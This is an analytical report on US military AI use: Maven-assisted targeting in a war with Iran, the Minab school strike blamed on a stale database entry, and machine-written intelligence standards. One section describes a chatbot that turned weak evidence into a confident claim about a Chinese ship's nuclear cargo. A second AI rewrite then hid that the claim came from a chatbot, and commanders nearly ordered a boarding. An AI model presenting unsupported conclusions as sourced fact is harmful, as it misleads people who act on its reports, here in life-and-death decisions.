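Other work moved to people outside the targeting cell. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, recruited the companies and integrated their products. The cell's count of 20 people excludes the companies' engineers and the analysts elsewhere who maintain the government's files on foreign buildings. A targeting cell can be very small if it relies on those files being accurate.

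Some jobs were new, such as validating the labels that the models produced and noticing when a model got worse. Once, soldiers saw that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and worked with its developers to improve it. The developers built, tested and revised the software in 90-day cycles, so the soldiers also had to keep learning how it behaved.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough to reject an obvious mistake on the screen, but not to find out whether a building had changed hands since somebody last updated its file.

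A commander could, though, use some of the freed staff to check targets much more carefully. If 200 of the 1,980 people no longer needed each worked a 12-hour shift every day reviewing 1,000 targets, each target would get 2.4 person-hours of review. The cell would still be about a ninth of its old size.

### Old and new figures

The published figures on Maven come from different years, and those from before 2025 are now history.

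| Measure | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Objects identified correctly | Published in 2024 (history) | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% |
| The same in bad weather or poor visibility | Published in 2024 (history) | Maven below 30% |
| Data sources feeding Maven at Central Command | 2024 (history) | 179 |
| Users | May 2025 | More than 20,000 |
| Users | About spring 2026 | Roughly 80,000 |
| Targets struck in Iran, first 24 hours | From 28 February 2026 | More than 1,000 |
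| Targets struck in Iran, first month | To late March 2026 | 13,000, or about 430 a day |

Air Force Times reports that the accuracy figures are Pentagon data published by Bloomberg. They do not separate objects that Maven missed from objects it labelled wrongly, though a missed tank survives and a tractor labelled as a tank may be bombed. We can also learn little from the figures about the school in Minab, because the mistake there was about who used the building. Software that recognised every object perfectly would still have marked a building there.

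CSIS inferred the figure of 80,000 users from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Industry sources also said that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had added many data sources since 2024. The Pentagon has made Maven a permanent programme, and its budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system that helps manage battles.

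### The first day and the ninth month

CSIS estimates that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what American forces could manage before Maven, but it does not say which earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Software alone cannot produce such an increase, because each strike also needs a missile or an aircraft. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose the weapons.

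Pentagon policy still required people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds (Defense One, 2026). The order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in September and summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Staff therefore had much less time to settle the target list than in earlier wars, so they used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours.

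Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot was apparently not decisive in selecting targets. The difference may not matter much for the school, because the building had been in the government's files for years before any language model could have suggested it.

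*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month. The daily average was close to the Israeli army's in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza, and American commanders also began to run out of targets. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

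Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He said that people use Maven mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that it does not assess whether striking them will win the war. Faster targeting may still have saved American lives by helping to destroy missile launchers before they fired. But the number of targets struck cannot show whether it did, or whether Iran was close to giving up.

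### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Anyone with satellite pictures taken over time could have seen the school being separated from the base. The dates in the table come from the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry, as reported by the New York Times and relayed by Defense One; a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026); and Erfan's and The Decoder's summaries of later reporting.

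| Date | Change at the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence goes up between the school and the base. |
| Mid-2015 to early 2016 | Builders add separate entrances. |
| By 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth. |
| 2018 | A satellite picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. |
| 2019 | An American intelligence analyst records that the site has changed. |
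| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it. |
| 28 February 2026 | American missiles hit the school. |

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, according to Bloomberg's investigation. It was the start of the school week. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) describes families racing to the school to take their children home after the first attacks of the war. A few children in the prayer room survived under the rubble.

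Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded, as last updated in October. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. In March, the public broadcaster NPR put the toll at 165 or more, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), while Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175. The highest figure, 182, comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The later independent counts are near the bottom of the range, but in every count most of the dead were children.

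### How the mistake survived for years

The Los Angeles Times gives the fullest account of MIDB, the database where American planners look up fixed targets, and The Decoder summarises its report. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. It listed the school as part of an Iranian naval facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs MIDB, was years late in replacing it with a more automated system, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. During fighting in Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

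In 2019 an analyst noted in a digital intelligence tool that the site had changed. The tool wasn't connected to MIDB, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. At least two intelligence databases had the same problem. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody corrected its entry. The analyst had done the difficult part by recognizing that a building listed as military no longer was, so the failure was in passing on that finding.

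According to the New York Times, planners used a picture that was seven years old, which would date it to around 2019. If so, its age is only part of the explanation, because the play area had been visible since 2017 and the painted playground since 2018. A sharp enough picture from 2019 should have shown a school to anyone checking for one. A planner who began with a database entry for a naval facility may have checked only that the building was still standing.

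Planners could have caught the mistake in the days before the strike. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerts prompting users to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab, which relays the report, the sources believed that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike.

Bloomberg's sources, however, said that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. Both accounts could be true. The alerts may have been in a separate program, or they may have shown only that a file was old, not that a newer picture contradicted it. An alert about age is easy to dismiss if hundreds of other files have one too. The published accounts do not establish whether an officer dismissed a warning about this school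 or waited for one that never came, which is an important difference.

American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not establish whether anyone requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career, and said he could barely find people to do it in 2017, after the armed forces had concentrated on counterterrorism for years.

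### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

Until 2025 the Pentagon was building up a staff whose work included catching mistakes like this one. Its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, from August 2022, set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. The plan called for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, specialists in the military commands, a database of incidents, and training for red teams. Red teams are independent groups that challenge a plan, and their tasks here included catching targets that planners had misidentified.

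The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the Pentagon had made progress on all 11 of the plan's objectives by February 2025. That month, senior officials proposed abolishing the centre or shrinking it severely. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but the commands had already lost or reassigned many of the specialists. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors, and the committee in charge of the plan stopped meeting. The Pentagon did not fully meet any of the 11 objectives by the deadline.

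The plan already had problems before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for what. The incident database was due to open in October 2025, but users who tested it found it unusable. It would have recorded harm after strikes, so even a working version might not have corrected the entry for Minab. Red teams were more likely to help, since their job is to argue that a target is wrong, which gives them a reason to look for a newer picture.

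The inspectors also found that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, had not defined how certain intelligence must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had only asked for standard terms to express certainty. The inspectors answered that the terms appeared in doctrine, which commanders may treat as advice.

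The inspectors worked between October 2024 and September 2025, before the war, so they did not examine the school strike. They concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. Just Security, an American legal journal, wrote that the Pentagon was violating the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department did comply, because it had appointed the required official and the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for the compliance plan the inspectors recommended.

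The centre had 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to another, unreleased Pentagon report cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The centre was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg reported that fewer than 20 such staff remained across the department, and that none had reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

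One person cannot check 1,000 targets in a day. At an hour each, the work would take 42 days without sleep. The full team of ten, working 12-hour days, would have needed more than a week, so it would still have had to choose which targets to examine. A building beside a medical clinic and a playground should have been high on its list, but the team could have known to put it there only if somebody had told them about the clinic and playground.

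In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. This is plausible for the year as a whole, but for Minab it depends on whether anyone would have used a map or picture that differed from what the planners already had.

### People, pace or the database

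Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that the many critics who had blamed AI within days of the strike were wrong. Its sources, including former military officials, said that people had overlooked clear signs of a school. If so, a program might have caught them. Some targeting experts hope that connecting the databases and adding more AI will reduce future errors, according to the Los Angeles Times. A program could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person.

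A rough calculation suggests that checking targets by machine could be practical. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and a program catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 correct ones. It would flag about 59 targets. At an hour each, 20 people could review them in about three hours, and if they recognised the real errors, only one would remain. Palantir evidently thinks such a check is feasible, because after the strike it added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies that people have missed. The company denied that its software was at fault and said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

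But Maven was already in use on 28 February and did not prevent the mistake. The better check was still only an idea, though some staff apparently thought they already had it. It would also have needed evidence from a source other than MIDB. The school's entry was wrong in both MIDB and the target list, so a program that compared the two would have found that they agreed.

Defense One gave more weight to the pace, arguing that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate each step. The late order to attack supports this, as do the CNN sources who said colleagues had ignored warnings for the sake of speed. Striking more targets also leads to more mistakes, even if the share of bad entries stays the same. If one entry in 500 is as wrong as the one for Minab, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every five days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day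 will hit about two wrong ones daily.

Lack of time in late February can explain why staff skipped the last check, but not why the earlier reviews failed. The school was a fixed building, and the military had years to correct its entry. The analyst's note was available for almost seven of those years.

The argument for blaming the database is that a careful staff member could have spent two hours reading the entry and its attached papers and still approved the strike. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI that copies the existing process can make that kind of error faster. Militaries do not get features that would protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

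Still, the people who used MIDB had known since at least the campaign in Syria that it was out of date, which was a reason to look at a recent picture before firing. A school got onto the list because of the database and stayed there because checks were skipped. Maven probably made it possible to produce such a long list at such short notice, and it may also have given staff confidence that somebody, or something, had already checked the list. The best evidence for this last point is the report that some of them expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

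### An inquiry without published results

An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that its findings reached Central Command in April and that the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence.

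On the day the inspector general's report became public in May, the commander of the war told Congress that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the cancelled database might have helped corroborate them. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base.

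In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not released it as of 26 November, so the accounts of the old picture, the ignored alerts and the staff who trusted Maven come from unnamed officials. The report could show whether an alert appeared for this target, who dismissed it, and whether anyone asked for vetting.

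## The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, American forces also nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified it as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as a normal intelligence report. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. The error was new, unlike the database entry for the school in Minab, which had been wrong for years.

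### What CNN's sources said

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that the report circulated within the US military that spring and "immediately set off alarm bells". The fullest retelling of their article is Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026).

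The false report began with intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret government signals intelligence and produced a wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst used AI again to rewrite the answer in the usual form of an intelligence report, which then went out to military officials.

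According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials reexamined the intelligence behind the report and learned that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

CNN's sources did not all describe the same parts of the episode.

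| CNN's sources | What they said |
|---|---|
| Four | The military moved to intercept the ship because of the report. |
| Two | Armed personnel were preparing to board. |
| Two | Military aircraft were in the air. |
| One | The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". |
| One | Hallucinations of this type had not been isolated in the intelligence community. |

Accounts differ on who described the aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes this detail to two people other than the two who described the boarding party. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a personal newsletter, attributes it to one of those two and a fifth person. CNN had only four or five anonymous sources for the main events. Newspapers in Israel, Singapore and China repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN,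 so their agreement does not confirm it.

### What remains unknown

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Officials may know and have kept it secret. But American forces never boarded the ship, so anything officials know about its cargo must come from documents or other intelligence. "Entirely false" may mean only that the evidence never supported the chatbot's conclusion.

CNN also could not establish whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told the network that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so the difference may not have affected accuracy much. It does matter for secrecy, because the chatbot drew on classified intercepts. That suggests an approved system on a government network. If the analyst instead pasted the intercepts into a public website, that was also a security breach.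 Staff had a growing choice of approved tools by then. Orland (2026) notes in *AI hallucination of Chinese nuclear components almost led to US military attack* that the Pentagon had announced its GenAI.mil platform, based on Google's Gemini, in December 2025, and that Anthropic offers a version of Claude for American intelligence work.

Most accounts credit unnamed officials with finding the error. The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst, possibly by misreading a sentence about the analyst who used the chatbot. None of the accounts explains why anyone checked the report or says how soon after its release the first doubts arose, so we cannot tell how long commanders believed it.

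### From the manifest to the boarding party

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Here the word could mean either that the chatbot invented an item that was not on the manifest or that it misjudged a real one.

Suppose that the manifest lists 40 vacuum pumps. Some vacuum pumps go to uranium enrichment plants, and others go to factories that pack cheese. A public website mentions that the buyer once supplied a nuclear research institute. In an intercepted call, the buyer's manager asks the shipper to keep the delivery quiet, because he hopes to avoid customs duty. A chatbot could combine these three facts and conclude that the ship is carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme, although the facts do not establish that. (The pumps are imaginary, since nobody has published the real details.)

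Anyone with the manifest could catch an invented item in a minute or two. Catching the mistake about the pumps would take longer, because someone would have to look up the model number or ask an engineer who knows enrichment equipment. In the missile truck example, a linguist, an imagery specialist and an analyst each handled one piece of evidence, so a reviewer could find where a mistake had entered. Here the chatbot interpreted and combined the evidence in one answer.

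The analyst was the first person who could have stopped the error, but did not notice it. A fluent answer may discourage checking. Defense One describes research from the Wharton business school that found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results. The conclusion may also have seemed plausible to an analyst who remembered an earlier seizure. According to Brittiney V, citing the Wall Street Journal, American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in December 2025 and seized components of Chinese origin that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile programme.

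A second person should have reviewed the draft next. That review was the best chance to stop the report, because it comes before distribution. No reviewer appears in the published accounts. If there wasn't one, requiring one would be a fairly simple remedy. The problem is harder if a reviewer approved the draft, because reviewers would then have to check drafts against their sources even when the drafts look complete.

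The report then reached many more readers, but that did not mean it was checked more often. An officer who receives a report that has already gone to several headquarters may reasonably assume that somebody has verified it.

### A standard report without the usual work

The analyst could easily tell that the first answer came from a chatbot, but after the second use of AI, commanders could not tell where the information had come from. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable.

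Readers have had good reason to trust a report in the standard format. An analyst used to have to put some effort into producing one, including finding the sources again to cite them and deciding how confident to be. A reader who saw the usual headings could infer that somebody had probably done this work, but AI can now produce the headings when nobody has done it.

The rewriting can also change what a claim appears to rest on. The chatbot's first answer might have been that the pumps "could be" for enrichment. In the style of an intelligence report, this might become "signals intelligence and open sources indicate that the ship is carrying enrichment equipment". The sentence looks well supported because both kinds of source exist, but neither identifies the pumps as enrichment equipment. The language model made that connection, and a reader would have no way of knowing that.

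Such a report can look far more reliable than it is. Suppose that one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear parts, and that a chatbot correctly flags 99% of those ships but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Because ships carrying nuclear parts are rare, as plotters were among telephone users, only about 9% of those it flags will be carrying them.

A commander who has found 95% of standard reports to be correct will assume the next one is almost certainly correct too. But when a report contains one of these findings and nobody has checked it, the report will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the standard format would show the commander such odds.

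Secrecy can make it harder to trace a claim whose source has been lost. An officer without access to the intercepts cannot check what was in them, much as FBI field agents could not see where the NSA's tips came from.

AI can rewrite text without losing the record of where each claim came from. If software had linked each sentence to its source, a reviewer in the pumps example would have seen at once that nothing supported the word "enrichment". Even a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given commanders a reason to ask for the manifest. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require systems to be traceable. But according to CNN, organisations use different tools and safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output.

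### Why the last check worked

The officials who stopped the boarding checked the intelligence the report was based on. Rereading the report alone would probably have convinced them, as it had convinced the commanders. NORAD's officers similarly rejected their false alarms by checking the processed display against the sensors.

The type of operation probably helped too. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots covers only 15 nautical miles in an hour, so officials lose little by spending another hour on the file. A boarding party also needs to know what to search for. Whoever planned the search may have asked which containers held the parts and what the parts looked like, and the report might not have contained good answers. Officials also had only one ship to consider, whereas American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war and could not have given each of them this much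 attention.

How dangerous the episode was depends on why the officials checked the underlying intelligence. If American forces always do so before boarding a foreign ship, the check was likely to catch the error, and the episode was less dangerous than it sounds. If they checked only because one officer felt uneasy, a different officer might have let the operation go ahead. CNN's account fits either explanation. The late discovery is a little worrying, since a routine review would ideally take place before the aircraft left.

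The statement that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source. According to *The Maritime Executive*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which seems more likely than war. If the cargo was harmless, the search would have shown it, and the United States would have had to explain its actions to China. Something similar happened in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting.

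Still, the *Yinhe* inspection took place in port with China's agreement. Armed Americans boarding a Chinese ship without permission during a war could have met resistance, and a death on either side would have made the dispute much harder to settle. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University warning about the risks of putting speed before verification. The article did not threaten retaliation. It appeared four days before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks expected to cover AI.

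### Would one careless report have been enough anyway?

CNN's account doesn't suggest that a flood of reports overwhelmed the staff. The problem came from one careless report by one analyst. A person could have made the same mistake without AI, and the *Yinhe* accusation shows that governments could make false claims about Chinese cargo long before chatbots existed. We don't know how many reports the analyst produced or how busy the reviewers were, so we cannot use this case as evidence that high volume defeats review.

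Low cost can cause trouble in other ways, though. It removes the effort that once made a standard report a sign of careful work, which can matter even if an office issues only one report a week. It also makes asking more questions easy, which can produce more false alarms. Suppose 50 analysts each ask a chatbot about one ship a day, and it wrongly finds weapons parts in 1% of harmless cargoes. It will raise a false alarm about every two days. If the analysts catch 95% of these, one gets through every 40 days, but if they grow less careful and catch only half, one gets through every four days.

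If analysts had to read each manifest and write each report themselves, they would look at fewer ships. They would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real shipments. If the officials were right about the cargo of the ship boarded in December, there are real shipments to find. Rather than ban chatbots from this work, an agency might do better to let them search manifests but require a person to confirm the cargo before anyone issues a report.

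At the commercial prices given earlier, a second model could also have compared the draft with the manifest for less than a dollar. It would probably have caught an invented item. It might have missed the first model's misjudgment of a real item, especially if it received that model's explanation along with the evidence. No published account mentions such a check. One of CNN's sources complained that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", according to Brittiney V. That is true, but an analyst can also use AI to find the relevant line of the manifest faster.

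It is unclear how often such errors happen, though one source told CNN that this was not an isolated case. Orland reports that 1.5 million Pentagon personnel had used the military's generative AI tools by June, but many of them may have used the tools for budgets or correspondence rather than intelligence. To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many AI-assisted intelligence reports were correct. Correct reports are unlikely to become news, so press coverage will tend to make the tools look worse than they are. Errors that nobody notices would make them look better.

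### The senators' letter

On 21 September, three senior Democratic senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked both men to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine the ship report and the Minab strike. The senators were Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee; Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee; and Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds defence. They also wanted investigators to find out whether the government had failed to disclose other serious mistakes involving AI targeting, and to make more of the findings public.

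The senators blamed a preference for speed over "effective governance". In January, Hegseth had announced a strategy to "unleash experimentation, eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. Officials defend the pace by arguing that the United States must not fall behind an adversary such as China. The strategy probably made it more likely that somebody would try a chatbot on a ship's manifest. But nobody can say how much the strategy contributed to this mistake without knowing which tool the analyst used, or under what rules.

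The letter also set the standard that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review process has ever removed every human error, and it is hard to see how one could remove every machine error. The senators made a better argument in singling out reports that might lead to military action against a nuclear-armed country. These are few enough that an agency could require a second person to check each one against its sources before release.

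The letter relied on press reports and added no evidence about the ship. Reed and Coons had been working on the issue before CNN's story. In June, Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) announced a bill to set a framework for the Pentagon's use of AI. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, and no inspector general appears to have published findings about the ship.

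Investigators may have better evidence than they would for a mistake made entirely by people. If the chatbot kept a log, they could see what the analyst asked, whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misjudged it, and whether its first answer contained doubts that the second use of AI removed.

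## Machine-written intelligence reports and the rules for checking them

The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship could not tell that a chatbot had identified its cargo. American intelligence agencies have rules that should prevent this. Analysts must cite their sources, state how sure they are, and tell readers when AI did much of the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite pictures and maps, and the CIA have said publicly that machines have written some of their products. Their disclosures show how the rules apply to these products, but not how often the products are wrong.

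### A label for untouched pictures

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told a conference in 2025 that every AI-generated product from his agency now carried a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he wanted military commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know that no person had touched the product, so that they could ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely.

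The label includes a grid that shows which steps a machine carried out, such as interpreting a picture or sending it to readers. If a person identified six launchers in the picture and a computer only distributed it, a reader can ask that person about them. If an algorithm identified the launchers, somebody may need to look at the picture for the first time. Another program fills in the grid from information attached to the product, so the label is only as accurate as that information.

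NGA would not release the template or its full wording. Whitworth described it without mentioning an error rate, the name of the model or the age of the picture. Without an error rate, an admiral who receives a machine-made picture of six launchers cannot tell whether the software is wrong once in 100 pictures or once in three. The label could also disappear if an analyst copies the finding into a longer report as "imagery shows six launchers".

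Whitworth said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may need to be "humble enough" to let a person double-check its work. Mistakes in those uses are the most likely to kill someone. But when a picture goes out without human review, only the recipient can check it, and a commander usually has less time and less training in imagery than NGA's analysts.

### The CIA's first machine-written report

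The CIA has disclosed less. Michael Ellis, its deputy director, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in its history (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

Other outlets made this sound more dramatic. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report written with no human involvement, and OODA Loop's *CIA Is Trusting AI to Help Analyze Intel from Human Spies* called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Both descriptions may be right, but Ellis's published remarks are not enough to judge them, because they omit the subject, who chose the question, whether anyone reviewed the text, and whether it reached a policymaker. "Report" is also ambiguous, since at the CIA it can mean either a write-up of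 what one source said or finished intelligence. Summarising a source's information is a much smaller job than judging what a foreign government will do next.

Ellis said the CIA would put AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software, which Semafor reported would happen within two years. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity, point out trends and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". Drafting key judgements is hard to separate from thinking, though, because they are an assessment's main conclusions, and an analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion has already been given an answer. Ellis also expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

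The CIA has changed its attitude quickly. In 2024, when many managers were still restricting generative AI, SCSP found that practitioners tended to see it as "just another software tool" and doubted that it added much to the work of a highly trained analyst. By June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was promising to take "smart risks" and correct course as needed. According to the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), the agency used to need up to 24 months to buy major technology and at least nine more to assess its security, but had recently made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months. Ratcliffe also said that only people can decide which path to follow.

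### The nine tradecraft standards

The main rules for American assessments are older than chatbots. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 agencies, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in its present form in January 2015 and has amended it since. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) covers every analytic product the agencies issue, so a machine-written assessment has to meet the same standards as any other. It should be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. It should also meet nine tradecraft standards:

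1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources.
2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Distinguish the evidence from assumptions and judgements.
4. Analyse alternative explanations.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how the judgement differs from earlier ones, or that it doesn't.
8. Make accurate judgements, including difficult ones.
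9. Use pictures, maps or charts where they help.

A language model can easily produce clear prose and a chart, but a reader cannot tell from the page whether they are accurate. It may take months or years to find out whether a prediction was right.

For uncertainty, the directive gives fixed meanings to ordinary words. Analysts choose from one of two sets of terms and should not mix them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
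|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, not how likely the event is. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. Because readers confuse the two, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

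### One paragraph tested

The CIA has not published its machine-written report, so an invented paragraph will have to do. Suppose a language model receives the evidence from the missile truck example: the translated telephone call, the captioned photograph and the informant's report. It writes:

> The coastal brigade is likely moving twelve missiles to firing positions, and we have high confidence in this judgement. Imagery shows six missile transporters near the shore. Signals intelligence and a human source confirm the deployment.

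The paragraph sounds professional, but it mentions three kinds of source without citing any. A companion rule, Directive 206, requires sourcing information in nearly every version of a covered product that an agency sends out. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* lists the forms this can take, including citations, descriptions of each source's quality, and an overall summary of the evidence. Describing the informant honestly would mean disclosing that his story came from the same office as the telephone call, so the writer could not claim that he "confirmed" it.

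The paragraph's first sentence breaks the rule against combining a likelihood with a confidence level, and the paragraph explains neither. The sources' shared origin also changes the probability. Suppose that missiles and water pipes seemed equally likely at first, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the cargo is missiles. If the three pieces were independent, the odds of missiles would be 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%, which the directive calls "almost certain". If all three go back to one call, the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, which the directive calls "likely".

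The sentence about the photograph presents a judgement as evidence. The picture shows only trucks under canvas, and the word "missile" came from the translated call.

A checker would need different material to find each fault.

| Fault | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Likelihood and confidence in one sentence | The paragraph |
| No citations | The paragraph |
| No alternative explanation | The paragraph, and some imagination to supply one |
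| "Missile transporters" presented as evidence | The photograph without its caption |
| "Tube" translated only as "launch tube" | The recording and someone who knows the language |
| Three sources with one origin | A record of where each source got its information |

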